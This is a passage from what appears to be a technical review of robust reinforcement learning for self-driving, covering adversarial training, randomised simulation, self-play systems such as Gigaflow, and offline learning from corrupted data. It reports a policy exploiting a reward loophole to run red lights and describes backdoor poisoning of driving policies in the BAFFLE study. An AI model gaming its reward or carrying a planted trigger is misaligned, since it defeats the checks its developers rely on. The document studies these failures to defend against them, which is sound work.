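CAT largely avoided this problem, and its policy completed 72.5 per cent of the route. CAT may still have reduced progress slightly. If crashes cut drives short, a policy with a third fewer crashes should get further along its routes, but CAT's policy did not. If a drive with a crash covers half as much of the route as one without, crash-free drives covered about 81 per cent of the route after ordinary training and 78 per cent after CAT.

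In SAGE's attacked scenes, the CAT-trained policy drove 22 per cent slower than the policy trained on recorded traffic, and the one trained on rule-based attacks drove 32 per cent slower. Although slowing down near a hostile driver is often sensible, much of this slowness was probably unnecessary, because the SAGE-trained policy drove slightly faster than the one trained on recorded traffic and had the fewest crashes of the four.

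Nie and colleagues also report that their policy performed best overall in ordinary replayed traffic. Keeping plenty of normal driving in training is another way to preserve performance in ordinary traffic. *Adv-BMT* (2025) pairs each recorded scene with one generated collision scene and reports better results in both standard and adversarial tests.

These tests are too short to rule out some forms of over-caution. At a busy junction, a policy that waits 10 seconds for a gap and one that waits two minutes look the same in an eight-second scene.

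## Simulation experiments: changed physics and large-scale self-play

An adversary can make a driving policy more robust, but the experiments so far show that it can easily disrupt training, for instance by stalling the car or causing crashes that nobody could avoid. A simpler approach is to train without an adversary and vary the simulation so widely that real conditions resemble some of the conditions in training. Developers can vary the physics, for example by changing the steering response from one drive to the next, or vary the traffic by filling the road with copies of the policy that have different goals.

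### Average worlds and worst worlds

In domain randomisation, the training program draws the simulator's settings at random for each drive. If D is the distribution it draws from, the policy maximises

average over P in D of V^π

A robust MDP instead maximises the minimum of V^π over an uncertainty set. Randomisation needs much less computation, because drawing a random world takes almost none, while finding the worst one requires a search.

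The two aims can produce different driving. In the earlier example of a car approaching a crossing, keeping speed is worth 10 − 110q, where q is the crash probability, and slowing down is worth 8. If the designer knows only that q lies between 0 and 0.03, and the program draws q evenly from this range, the average q is 0.015. Keeping speed is then worth 8.35 on average, so the randomised policy keeps its speed. A policy optimised for the worst case, q = 0.03, slows down. Rare extremes hardly affect the randomised policy, because if one crossing in 1,000 had a crash probability of 0.5, the average value of keeping speed would drop by only 0.05.

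Randomisation has an advantage over the rectangular uncertainty sets that most of the theory uses. The random settings usually stay fixed for a whole drive, so a policy with memory can respond to a slide at one bend by braking earlier at the next. Without memory, a policy needs one driving style that works tolerably on every surface.

Training against worst-case vehicle physics has had mixed results in driving. In lane-keeping experiments by Ma and colleagues, the limits on the adversary defined every position the car might reach next, so they were in effect an explicit uncertainty set. One of their methods handled a changed vehicle more safely than ordinary reinforcement learning, but most did worse.

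### How Gigaflow varies the traffic

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) tested broad variation on a very large scale. Apple's simulator, Gigaflow, runs 38,400 worlds at once, each with up to 150 road users. A single neural network controls every road user and learns from all their experience, without any human driving data. One training run covers 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on one computer with eight GPUs. The team estimates the cost at less than $5 per million km, or under $8,000 for the whole run.

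The program varies almost everything about a drive:

- Bodies: lengths run from 0.8 to 7 m, so the same network moves pedestrians, cyclists and trucks.
- Controls: throttle and steering respond with 0.8 to 1.25 times their normal strength, and the physics contain random noise.
- Aims: reaching a goal earns 1. A collision costs between 0 and 3, plus 0.1 for every m/s of speed, and running a red light costs between 0 and 1.
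- Roads: the training maps are eight synthetic CARLA maps, which the program stretches, shears and mirrors into 128 variants. Traffic lights have random timings, and some are missing.

At 10 m/s, a crash therefore subtracts 1 from the most reckless driver's reward, the same amount that reaching a goal adds, and 4 from the most careful driver's. Each road user receives its own reward weights and control strengths as inputs, but not those of others, so it cannot tell in advance whether an approaching car will give way and has to watch what the car does.

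Some drivers are also erratic. Up to 5 per cent occasionally stop observing other vehicles, and up to 10 per cent brake sharply at random moments. The algorithm does not train on these drivers' own actions, so the policy learns to cope with erratic driving without imitating it.

Even so, most of the simulated driving is uneventful. The training algorithm compares the result of each action with its critic's estimate and discards the record if the difference is below 1 per cent of a running maximum. This removes about 80 per cent of the records and makes training 2.3 times as fast. It also addresses the problem of rare events, because routine driving no longer dominates the updates. In a smaller experiment, policies trained without the filter levelled off at a lower score on one CARLA benchmark and missed up to 5 per cent of their goals.

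Gigaflow deliberately limits red lights in training to an unrealistic maximum of 10 seconds, because with discounting, a driver can lose more future reward by waiting at a long light than it would lose to the penalty for running it. The discount factor is 0.999 per 0.3-second step, so a driver who expects future rewards worth 3 loses about 0.1 by waiting 10 seconds and 0.54 by waiting a minute. If the penalty is 0.3, this driver would wait 10 seconds but not a minute. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues report that their policy, which reacts only to the current situation, still waits at much longer lights in the benchmarks.

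### Three million kilometres among copies

In self-play, the trained policy drove an average of over 3 million km, or 17.5 years of continuous driving, between incidents, defined as any collision or departure from the road. For reference, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues give the average distance that human drivers in the US cover between police-reported crashes, which is less than a third as far.

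This test was easier than the training. All 50 vehicles in each world were cautious copies of the policy, with the highest collision penalty. The simulator's physics had no noise, and it used CARLA's standard traffic lights. The policy chose an action 15 times a second instead of about three, and its observations exaggerated vehicle size by 10 cm on each side. The two published figures also imply an average speed of only about 20 km/h. It is impressive that cautious copies can avoid one another almost indefinitely in slow city traffic, but the result is not directly comparable to human crash rates, which come from driving among people who make mistakes.

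In Waymax, where the policy drove among cars that were not its copies, it collided in 187 of 44,097 scenes. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues reviewed every collision and judged that the policy could have avoided five of them. In most of the others, a simulated car swerved into the policy's car or the scene began with vehicles already overlapping. The scenes last eight seconds each, or 98 hours in total, so the policy had an avoidable collision about once every 20 hours. In self-play, it went nearly 8,000 times as long between incidents of any kind. The Waymax scenes probably contain more difficult interactions per minute, and the simulated drivers are crude, but the gap is too wide for the self-play figure to predict performance in mixed traffic.

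The policy outperformed other methods in three tests. It scored 93 on the CARLA Leaderboard 1.0 routes, against 90 for the best earlier program in the same set-up. On nuPlan, a benchmark based on recorded driving in four cities, it scored 93.8 against 92.2. In Waymax, its collision rate was 0.43 per cent, against 4.59 per cent for a policy that imitated human drivers. Gigaflow trains on variants of CARLA's maps, so only the nuPlan and Waymax roads were new to the policy.

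In both the nuPlan and Waymax tests, the other cars follow versions of the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that sets a car's acceleration from its speed and the gap ahead. Recordings of human drivers supply the starting positions and, in Waymax, the paths, but the cars don't react to the policy as humans would. The paper's abstract therefore overstates these tests by describing them as taking place among human drivers.

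### The Tartu study

In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) adapted the approach for a car that they hope to run in Tartu, Estonia. They trained two networks with PufferDrive, an open-source simulator, and did not aim to match Gigaflow's benchmark scores. One network resembles Gigaflow's with an added memory, and the other is a Transformer that uses only the current observation. The table compares the Transformer with Gigaflow, and its last three rows refer to the CARLA Leaderboard 1.0 routes.

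| | Gigaflow | Tartu Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Training maps | Synthetic CARLA maps, 136 km of lanes | Map of Tartu, 436 km of lanes |
| Network size | About 6 million parameters | 638,000 parameters |
| Simulated experience | About 9,500 years | 57 years |
| Steering and acceleration strength | 0.8 to 1.25, known to the policy | 0.9 to 1.1, hidden from the policy |
| Driving score | 93 | 29 |
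| Share of route completed | 97% | 84% |
| Infraction factor | 0.95 | 0.41 |

The study's best evidence for domain randomisation concerns steering and acceleration. CARLA passes a policy's commands through a more complex model of the car instead of applying them directly. When Sisask and colleagues trained policies without the random factors, the policies steered too much or too little in CARLA and made no meaningful progress. A policy trained with exact steering never has to correct a turn that comes out too wide. Random errors of up to 10 per cent make such corrections routine, without an adversary to choose the errors.

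The variation in road grip is of limited use because low friction matters only in fast bends. The simulator draws a hidden friction coefficient between 0.7 and 1.3, so the limit on the car's total acceleration is never below 6.9 m/s². The policy can request at most 4 m/s² of braking, or 4.4 with the random factor, so the limit never affects braking in a straight line. Snow and ice have coefficients far below 0.7, so training would not include the longer stopping distances of Estonian winters.

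### Broken rules and loopholes

CARLA's driving score multiplies the share of the route completed by a factor that shrinks with each infraction. With Gigaflow's infraction factor, the Tartu Transformer would have scored about 80 instead of 29, so most of the gap comes from infractions. Most of the Transformer's penalty was for running red lights and stop signs, and few of its infractions were crashes. Over three CARLA benchmarks, it had 15 collisions with vehicles and one with a pedestrian, which Sisask and colleagues consider broadly similar to Gigaflow's record.

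They inspected 110 red-light violations. In about 84 per cent, the light turned red after the car had crossed the stop line. They suspect that a difference in definitions is the cause. Their training penalised a car for touching the line while the light was red, whereas CARLA also penalises a car that has passed the line but is not yet fully inside the junction. The explanation is plausible but incomplete, because as far as they know, Gigaflow treated traffic lights in much the same way and had almost no violations.

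In the other 16 per cent, the policy exploited a loophole in its reward. The stop line covered only the lanes entering the junction, so the car moved into the oncoming lane, drove round the end of the line and went through on red without a penalty. Training with random physics or a worst-case adversary would not prevent this, because the detour earns more reward on any surface and in almost any traffic. Sisask and colleagues suggest adding a penalty for driving through the junction on red.

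Tartu has many more yield signs than stop signs, and the map does not distinguish them, so the training deliberately did not penalise a car for crossing either kind of line. Of 117 stop-sign violations, 62 per cent happened when there was no other vehicle the car had to deal with. In 24 per cent, the car stopped for another vehicle, but before or after the line. The remaining 14 per cent were dangerous.

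Waymax gives a better comparison of safety, since neither system had trained on its roads. The Transformer collided in 2.20 per cent of scenes and Gigaflow in 0.43 per cent. The Tartu study changed the map, the network and the amount of training at once, so it can't show which change accounts for the fivefold difference. In early experiments, larger networks made little difference, although Sisask and colleagues list larger networks and longer training among the possible remedies.

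### Situations that nobody varied

Cornelisse and colleagues tested a self-play policy on a situation missing from its training. They trained it on recorded Waymo scenes, taking the starting points and goals from the human driving. When trained on at least 10,000 scenes, the policy did as well on 10,000 new scenes from the same collection as on its training scenes. They then took 13 test scenes with 27 vehicles and placed each goal behind the vehicle, forcing it to turn round. The share of goals reached fell from 100 to 53.5 per cent, and 10 per cent of vehicles collided.

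Fewer than 2 per cent of vehicles in the recordings made a U-turn or reversed, and most of those that reversed were only leaving a parking space. Choosing goals at random in simulation easily produces more of these manoeuvres. Gigaflow draws goals from all over the map, and its fully trained policy reliably made U-turns in a test with closed roads.

After 15 minutes of further training on the 13 altered scenes, the policy of Cornelisse and colleagues reached every goal in them. This shows that developers can repair a known weakness quickly, but the policy may not have learned to make U-turns in general, because it was tested on the same scenes it was trained on.

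Several systems from 2026 vary what earlier ones kept fixed. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) runs self-play on a map of the target city, so the policy can adapt without recordings from there. In Gigaflow, pedestrians and cyclists move by the same equations as cars, so it models people on foot poorly. *SHRED* (2026) instead gives vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists separate physics, rewards and ways of choosing goals.

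Perception is a larger omission, because Gigaflow and the Tartu policies receive the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles as numbers instead of detecting them in camera images. During training, Gigaflow drops 40 to 50 per cent of the map points at random and shows each driver at most 20 other road users. This prepares a policy for accidental gaps in its input, but an attacker would choose which points to remove. Sisask and colleagues assume perfect detection and say that training for real traffic will have to include hidden objects and sensor errors. Self-play research has begun to move towards camera input. *Pictura* (2026) uses a perspective view, and *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) extends the method to end-to-end policies.

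### Conventions that only copies share

In a two-player zero-sum game such as chess, an equilibrium strategy secures at least its equilibrium value against any opponent. A program that finds such a strategy through self-play therefore has this guarantee even against opponents it never trained with. The guarantee does not carry over to general-sum games. Cornelisse and colleagues point out that most successes of self-play come from variants of zero-sum games, while driving is probably a general-sum game.

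Suppose two cars approach a junction, one on a main road and one on a side road. If everyone follows the same convention about which road goes first, nobody gains by breaking it. Copies of one policy can settle on either convention and never crash. If they settle on letting the side road go first, a copy on the side road will pull out in front of a human on the main road who expects priority.

The Tartu policy shows signs of this problem. Sisask and colleagues built 63 situations in which a car on a main road and a car behind a stop line would collide if neither changed speed. No collisions occurred, but in 59 per cent of cases the car on the main road gave way. Hiding the stop line from the policy changed the outcome in only one case, so the policy apparently made little use of it. We do not know how often this would cause a crash with a human driver, because the policy might still brake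 when the other car kept coming.

The policy was just as lax around pedestrians. It stopped in 39 per cent of cases when a pedestrian was waiting at a crosswalk. When the pedestrian was already crossing, it stopped in 14 per cent of cases, drove behind them in 71 per cent and drove in front in 15 per cent. Passing behind may be safe in a simulator where pedestrians follow fixed paths, but a real pedestrian might step back.

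In principle, Gigaflow's random reward weights should discourage reliance on a convention, because some drivers obey the rules and others do not. The Tartu study also randomised its rewards, and the policy's behaviour varied as intended. Drivers with a collision weight below 0.1 were involved in 49 per cent of collisions, although only 19 per cent of random pairs would include such a driver. But Sisask and colleagues concluded that their policies relied too heavily on cooperation. In CARLA, for example, a policy would pull out to overtake and meet an oncoming car, and both would brake in time but then remain stationary.

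Two rougher measures also suggest that self-play driving differs from human driving. In the same Waymax scenes, Gigaflow's policy drove 7 per cent farther than the recorded humans, and the Tartu Transformer drove 20 per cent farther. On a Waymo measure of realism, Gigaflow scored 0.62, about halfway between a policy that never moves (0.50) and recorded human driving (0.72). It still scored higher than several methods that learn from human data, mainly because it rarely crashed or left the road.

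### Anchoring self-play to human driving

Developers could add a reward for each missing convention, but some conventions are hard to define. Sisask and colleagues have not found a general way to compute whether a car has yielded at a line. Recorded human driving contains many examples of yielding, so a policy can learn to yield from them without a definition.

Chang, Rangesh and colleagues (2025), in *SPACeR*, combine self-play with a model trained on human driving. This reference model estimates how likely a human would be to take each possible action in a given scene. During self-play, the reward becomes

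task reward + α log π_ref(a | s)

where π_ref(a | s) is the reference model's probability for action a and α sets the strength of the anchor. A separate KL penalty keeps the policy's whole distribution over actions close to the human one.

If humans brake at an amber light with probability 0.9 and speed up with probability 0.1, then with α = 0.1 speeding up earns 0.22 less reward than braking. The policy therefore speeds up only if doing so adds more than 0.22 to the rest of its reward. Because the reference model rates every action by every vehicle, the policy receives this feedback at each decision instead of only after a crash or an arrival.

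Chang and colleagues trained on 10,000 Waymo scenes and tested on other scenes from the same dataset. The anchor raised the realism score from 0.710 for plain self-play to 0.741. Gigaflow's 0.62 comes from an earlier version of the measure, so the figures are not comparable. The anchor also reduced the cars' average distance from where the humans went, in the best attempt, from 12.7 m to 4.1 m. The reference model did better on both measures, with 0.766 and 1.5 m. However, the anchored policy had fewer collisions and road departures than the imitation models, and it simulated about nine times as many scenes per second.

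Chang and colleagues also trace some unrealistic driving to the task itself. In earlier systems, including that of Cornelisse and colleagues, a car earns its reward on reaching its goal and then disappears. This encourages unnatural acceleration and makes the road emptier and easier to drive as the scene goes on. With the anchor in place, Chang and colleagues could remove the goal reward without losing performance.

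An anchor may also hold the policy back. *TerraZero* (2026) argues that an earlier method, which adds an imitation loss to self-play, ties the policy to recorded behaviour when it might have found something better. This problem could be worst in an emergency. If the reference model gives a hard swerve a probability of 0.001, then with α = 0.1 each decision to swerve reduces the reward by 0.69. Two such decisions, or 0.4 seconds of swerving, would lose more reward than the 0.75 penalty for a collision in Chang and colleagues' reward, so the policy would get a higher reward by crashing. A good reference model would give swerving a higher probability in scenes where humans do swerve. But near-crashes are rare in the recordings, so the model's estimates are probably least reliable there.

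## Simulation experiments: offline learning from corrupted data

Recorded driving can teach a policy conventions that self-play misses, but only if the records are accurate. Most methods with theoretical guarantees for corrupted records require either conditions that traffic does not meet or computationally intractable searches. Researchers have therefore also built practical algorithms with weaker guarantees and tested them on deliberately corrupted data.

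Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2023) established the usual design for these tests in *Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Diverse Data Corruption*. They took data from D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets, corrupted 30 per cent of the records, trained a policy on the result and tested it in an uncorrupted simulator. The policy has to make a simulated robot run or hop forward, and none of the tasks involve driving. A score of 0 means the policy does no better than random actions, and 100 means it matches an expert.

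Random corruption shifts each number in a selected state, action or next state by up to one standard deviation of that quantity, and replaces selected rewards with random numbers between −30 and 30. Adversarial corruption changes states and actions within the same limits to make a trained value function's estimates as low as possible, and reverses the sign of rewards.

### Implicit Q-learning

Among the existing algorithms in these tests, implicit Q-learning (IQL) had the best average score. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine introduced it in 2021. It learns three things:

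- Q(s, a), the value of taking action a in state s. The algorithm fits it to the target r + γV(s′) by minimising the squared error.
- V(s), the value of a state. The algorithm fits it to the Q-values of recorded actions, but an error counts more when Q is above V than when it is below.
- The policy, which imitates recorded actions with weights exp(β[Q(s, a) − V(s)]), where β sets how strongly it prefers the better ones.

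Suppose that in one situation half of the recorded drivers braked and half accelerated, and that braking has a value of 10 and accelerating a value of 0. If errors for values above V count nine times as much as errors for values below it, V settles at 9, close to the value of the best recorded action. With β = 0.3, braking then gets 20 times the weight of accelerating.

Many offline algorithms choose the action with the highest estimated value, and false records can make an unrecorded manoeuvre look best. Implicit Q-learning (IQL) trains its policy only to imitate recorded actions, with weights based on estimated values. A wrong estimate therefore changes how much weight a recorded action gets but does not push the policy towards an unrecorded one. When Yang and colleagues removed parts of IQL in turn, they found that this weighted imitation contributed more to its robustness than the asymmetric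 fit of the value function V.

Behaviour cloning lost only 0.4 per cent of its score under random corruption, but this overstates its robustness, because half of the tests corrupted rewards or next states, which it does not use. It also scored only 23.7 on average, compared with 43.6 for IQL, because it imitates all recorded actions equally, including those of bad drivers.

Yang and colleagues prove a bound on how much corruption can reduce IQL's performance, but it is too loose to explain these results. With γ = 0.99, rewards between −1 and 1 and ideal coverage, the corruption term is 20,000√(ζ/N), where ζ is the total corruption and N is the number of records. Two policies' returns can differ by at most 200, so the bound is informative only if corruption averages less than 0.0001 per record.

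### False next states and Robust IQL

IQL coped badly with one kind of error. On Hopper, it scored 69.7 with false rewards but 1.3 with false next states.

The target r + γV(s′) explains the difference. A false reward shifts the target by a limited amount. A false next state makes the algorithm evaluate V at a state that may resemble nothing in the data, where a neural network's estimate can be very wrong. That error spreads to Q, then to V, and then to the targets of other records. Yang and colleagues found that false next states gave the targets heavy tails, meaning that extreme values were far more common than in a normal distribution. False rewards hardly changed the distribution of the targets.

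Their algorithm, Robust IQL, makes three changes. The first replaces the squared error in the fit of Q with the Huber loss:

x²/(2δ) if |x| ≤ δ, and |x| − δ/2 otherwise

Here x is the error and δ is the cut-off beyond which a larger error has no more influence on the estimate. Suppose nine targets for the same state and action equal 10, and the tenth, computed from a false next state, equals 1,000. Minimizing squared error gives their mean, 109, while minimizing the Huber loss with δ = 1 gives 10.1.

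The second change is to how the algorithm combines several estimates of Q. Ordinary IQL trains two networks and uses the lower estimate. This helps against most corruption, because the estimates differ more on corrupted records, so using the lower one penalises those records. But when the next states are false, the estimates can differ enormously, and repeatedly choosing the lower one drives them towards minus infinity. Robust IQL trains more networks and uses a low quantile instead of the minimum. With five networks and a quantile of 0.25, it takes the second-lowest value, so a single extreme estimate cannot set the result.

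The third change, observation normalisation, subtracts each input's mean and divides by its standard deviation. Without it, a distance measured in hundreds of metres could outweigh a heading measured in radians. Normalisation helped under every kind of corruption tested, although earlier work had found little benefit from it on clean data.

The table averages the published scores over the three robots, HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Hopper.

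| Corrupted element | IQL, random | Robust IQL, random | IQL, adversarial | Robust IQL, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | 33.5 | 39.4 | 34.4 | 52.2 |
| Action | 63.3 | 72.7 | 31.0 | 53.8 |
| Reward | 59.1 | 70.5 | 57.8 | 65.0 |
| Next state | 18.6 | 57.6 | 9.3 | 54.0 |
| Average | 43.6 | 60.0 | 33.1 | 56.2 |

Nearly 60 per cent of the gain under random corruption came from the tests with false next states. Removing the Huber loss hurt Robust IQL more than removing either of the other changes. Robust IQL still performed worst with false states under both kinds of corruption.

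### TRACER

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-based Offline Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for Robustness under Diverse Data Corruptions*, tried to identify the false records during training. (The Rui Yang who led this work is not the one who led Robust IQL.) Their method, TRACER, estimates a distribution of possible returns for each recorded action instead of a single value. It measures the distribution's spread by its entropy H and weights the record by 1/exp(H) in one part of the training loss, so a record gets 37 per cent as much weight as one whose entropy is lower by 1.

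When only one element was corrupted, TRACER scored slightly higher than Robust IQL, with 61.1 against 60.0 under random corruption and 58.1 against 56.2 under adversarial corruption. The difference was larger when Yang and colleagues corrupted all four elements. They separately corrupted 30 per cent of the states, of the actions, of the rewards and of the next states, which left about 76 per cent of records with at least one error. TRACER scored 24.5 on average, Robust IQL 20.3 and IQL 18.3. All three policies are poor, so the results show how difficult mixed corruption is more than which method is best. TRACER also takes about twice as long to train as Robust IQL.

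### Sequence models

A Decision Transformer does not use value targets, so a false state is one bad input among many, and its error cannot spread through the value function V to the targets of other records. The model treats a trajectory as a sequence, much as a language model treats text, and predicts each action from earlier states and actions and from the total reward still to come. To use it, a developer specifies a high total reward.

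Xu, Yang and colleagues (2024) found in *Tackling Data Corruption in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Sequence Modeling* that the unmodified Decision Transformer withstood corruption well, especially when they kept only 10 per cent of the data. Their Robust Decision Transformer adds three techniques. It randomly drops parts of the network's internal representation of each input, so that the model relies less on any one part. It multiplies the loss for each action or reward by exp(−β × error²), so that records the model predicts badly have almost no effect on training. It also permanently replaces a recorded action or reward with the model's prediction when the error is far above average. Together these techniques improved the overall score by 29 per cent over the plain Decision Transformer. The method does not correct states, which have too many dimensions to predict reliably.

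### Repairing the dataset

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *ADG*, simulated perfect detection of false records by deleting exactly the ones they had corrupted. Performance did not fully recover, particularly with small datasets, and the sequence models stopped working because the deletions left gaps in their trajectories.

ADG therefore repairs the records. It uses diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from data and are best known for generating images. An ordinary diffusion model trained on partly false data would learn to reproduce the errors. ADG works in three stages:

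1. It adds so much extra noise to every record that clean and false ones become hard to tell apart, and trains a first model on these noisier versions.
2. This model estimates how much noise each original record contains, given the records just before and after it. ADG flags those above a threshold.
3. It trains a second model on the remaining records and uses it to replace the flagged ones.

The repaired data is an ordinary dataset, so any offline algorithm can use it. Liu and colleagues tested five algorithms on 12 robot tasks, using only 1 or 10 per cent of the original data for half of the tasks. The table gives average scores before and after repair for four of the five algorithms.

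| Algorithm | Random, states only | Random, all elements | Adversarial, states only | Adversarial, all elements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | 24.9 → 37.4 | 19.0 → 34.0 | 32.2 → 37.9 | 33.6 → 42.0 |
| Robust IQL | 24.7 → 40.2 | 22.9 → 37.0 | 31.1 → 39.4 | 27.5 → 39.4 |
| Decision Transformer | 45.0 → 58.3 | 32.7 → 41.0 | 46.2 → 60.4 | 47.8 → 54.1 |
| Robust Decision Transformer | 51.9 → 57.8 | 51.8 → 55.7 | 51.3 → 57.6 | 41.7 → 49.3 |

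Repairing the data raised every average score. Liu and colleagues also claim that, under random corruption, a standard algorithm with repaired data beats its robust version without repair in nearly all cases. The claim does not hold for the Decision Transformer when all elements are corrupted. The standard version scored 41.0 with repaired data, while the robust version scored 51.8 without repair.

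More surprisingly, Robust IQL did no better than plain IQL in three of the four columns before repair. Robust IQL and ADG share two authors, so this result can't be blamed on a rival group's careless copy. The small datasets may be part of the reason, and so may the way the data were stored. Liu and colleagues corrupted whole trajectories, so a false next state in one record was also the false current state in the following one. The network had therefore trained on that state, and its value estimate there was probably less extreme. If so, the heavy tails that Robust IQL handles best were milder in this test. Driving logs are normally continuous recordings, so the trajectory version matches them more closely.

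Two other papers extend this work. *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2025) changes only the optimiser, which searches for network weights that can be altered slightly without raising the loss much. This improved both IQL and Robust IQL. *Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption* (2025) covers policies that learn first from recorded data and then from their own experience, with corrupted data in both phases. A vehicle fleet that keeps learning after deployment would face the same problem, because a faulty sensor keeps producing corrupted data.

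### Evidence from driving tasks

TRACER was tested on only one driving task, a D4RL lane-keeping task in CARLA. With all four elements corrupted at the usual 30 per cent, TRACER did better than IQL and Robust IQL. Yang and colleagues present the scores only as a chart and do not count collisions.

The other evidence concerns deliberate tampering. In *BAFFLE*, Gong, Yang and colleagues (2022) studied backdoors, hidden behaviours that false training data can implant. A policy with a backdoor drives normally until a particular pattern appears in its observations, and then it drives badly. They falsified 10 per cent of the records in four datasets, three from simulated robots and one from the CARLA lane task, and trained policies with nine offline algorithms, none of which was designed for corrupted data.

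On the lane task, the false records lowered returns in normal driving by 0.7 per cent on average, so an ordinary test would not have revealed them. When the pattern was present for 20 decisions, about a tenth of a typical drive, returns fell by an average of 47.4 per cent. Gong and colleagues measure this fall on a scale whose lowest point is set by a deliberately bad policy.

That average includes five algorithms that had barely learned to drive. Their returns in normal driving were between −34 and 49, when the best policy trained on clean data reached 440. The other four are more informative:

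| Algorithm | Return, normal driving | Return, pattern present |
|---|---|---|
| IQL | 420 | 379 |
| CQL | 419 | 216 |
| Behaviour cloning | 400 | 207 |
| BCQ | 221 | 23 |

CQL and BCQ are two other standard offline algorithms. On average, the four algorithms lost about a third of their performance. IQL lost the least, but it still lost between 59 and 80 per cent on the three robot tasks.

Further training on clean data hardly helped. Gong and colleagues also conclude that existing methods struggle to detect the backdoors. On the lane task, however, a method that groups observations by the network's internal response found every tampered observation for IQL, CQL and behaviour cloning, but none for BCQ. It raised no false alarms for CQL and few for IQL, but about half of its alarms for behaviour cloning were false.

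Robust losses would probably do little against this kind of tampering, because the false rewards were within the normal range and would not look like outliers. COPA's voting certificates apply to deliberate poisoning, but only when far fewer than a tenth of the trajectories in a large log are false.

Abdullah Hosseini and Junaid Qadir studied tampering during online training, using a small simulated vehicle that steers from camera images. According to a summary by Duckietown, the robotics platform they used, policies trained with PPO got worse quickly under attack. Altered images led the vehicle to drive in circles, and tampered rewards taught it to drive the wrong way along the road. The study does not test a defence, and it leaves trials on the physical robot to future work.

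### How real errors differ from the tests

The standard corruption is large, brief and independent from one record to the next. If the distances to other cars are spread evenly between 0 and 200 m, their standard deviation is 58 m, and random corruption would shift a selected distance by 29 m on average. In a log with ten records a second, the other car would appear to jump that far and back within a fifth of a second. A simple speed check would find most of these errors before training.

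Real faults often last longer and look more plausible than those in the tests. A misaligned sensor might shift every distance by 2 m for months, affecting all the records, while the tests leave 70 per cent of each element clean. ADG would also have trouble with this error, because it compares each record with its neighbours, which would all share it. The laser faults that Ivanov and colleagues saw on their small racing car also followed patterns that independent noise does not reproduce.

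Tracking software can also miss vehicles or record ones that are not there. The earlier check of UniAD showed that detection from cameras is far from perfect even on real street images. Published datasets should have better labels, because their makers can use more sensors, later frames and human checks, but an ordinary fleet's logs may depend on whatever the cars detected at the time.

Such errors can be dangerous without being outliers. Suppose the tracker keeps an oncoming car in the log for two seconds after the car has turned off the road. The driver sees the way is clear and turns left. The log then shows a car turning across oncoming traffic and earning the full reward for a completed turn. The action is common and the reward is normal, so neither the Huber loss nor the Robust Decision Transformer is likely to discount the record. A better test for driving would delete vehicles, add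 phantom ones, swap vehicle identities and shift clocks for several seconds at a time.

### Real crashes as outliers

Like trimming, a loss that discounts extreme results may also discount real crashes. In the earlier log of 1,000 merges with 20 crashes, the Huber loss with δ = 1 puts the value of merging at 0.98 instead of −0.02, so the car merges when it should wait. A million merges in the same proportions would give the same result. For the car to wait, δ would have to exceed 39. TRACER's experiments mostly used δ = 0.1 and never went above 1, although their rewards were on a different scale.

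Yang and colleagues, who developed Robust IQL, prove that Huber regression recovers the correct value as data accumulate if the noise averages zero. The merge example shows that Huber regression with a fixed cut-off cannot do this when the noise is lopsided, as it is when most drives go slightly better than average and a few end in disaster.

With the Huber loss, the algorithm still learns the correct value of a situation that always ends in a collision, because all the targets are low. The loss underweights crashes earlier, when the car is choosing whether to merge and a crash is only one of the possible outcomes. The correct value matters most at this point because the car can still avoid the danger.

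The other methods could make related mistakes. TRACER gives less weight to actions whose returns vary widely, such as a merge that usually succeeds but sometimes ends in a crash. ADG might treat the sudden stop in a collision as noise and replace it with smoother driving.

The Robust Decision Transformer might erase emergency manoeuvres from its training data. Suppose one recorded action in 1,000 is a hard swerve that the model fails to predict, and its errors elsewhere are close to zero. The error for the swerve is then about 32 standard deviations above the mean, while the suggested threshold for replacing an action is about 5. The method would replace the swerve with ordinary steering, so the policy would lose its only examples of how to escape danger. It may be less likely to alter records of crashes, because the model's inputs include the reward still to come, which can indicate that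 a penalty is near.

The robot tests are poorly suited to measuring this. When Hopper falls, the episode ends and it earns no more reward, but it receives no penalty as extreme as the −50 for a crash. The experiments also report average returns, which can stay high even if a policy has learned nothing from rare disasters. TRACER's developers came closest to measuring this directly. They labelled clean and false records, hid the labels from the algorithm and checked which group had higher entropy. The false records usually did, increasingly so as training went on. But the clean group mixed common and rare events, so the comparison does not show how TRACER treats a rare event that really happened.

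The same experiment on a driving log could answer the question if researchers labeled genuine crashes separately and reported both the weight each method gives them and the policy's collision rate. As a simpler safeguard, a fleet operator could exempt crashes confirmed by repair bills or police reports from any discounting or data repair.

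## Tests on vehicles and the record of public roads

Nearly all the driving experiments so far took place in simulators. A real vehicle has sensor noise, delays and tyre behaviour that a simulator only approximates, but it can complete far fewer trials. A few hundred ordinary drives provide almost no information about rare crashes. Researchers can instead surround the vehicle with unusually dangerous traffic, then correct the measured crash rate for the added danger.

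### Hostile traffic on a test track

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) tested a real Lincoln MKZ hybrid in virtual traffic on two tracks in Michigan. One was a 4 km motorway circuit at the American Center for Mobility (ACM), and the other was Mcity, an urban track with intersections and roundabouts. The SUMO simulator generated the other vehicles, and a link between it and the car let the car and the simulated traffic react to each other.

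Reinforcement learning controlled the traffic, while the Lincoln ran Autoware, an open-source driving system. The car's crashes are therefore not evidence about learned driving policies, but the experiment is relevant because the same method could test any policy.

Training hostile traffic is difficult because even hostile vehicles rarely cause crashes. In a preliminary simulation, a network controlled the eight vehicles nearest the car and received a reward of 20 for each crash. Ordinary PPO made no progress because nearly all its data came from moments without danger. Feng and colleagues' method, dense reinforcement learning, estimates an upper limit on the chance of a crash within about a second. It deletes the moments without this danger and joins the rest together. This removed 99.3 per cent of the decisions and 80.5 per cent of the drives entirely.

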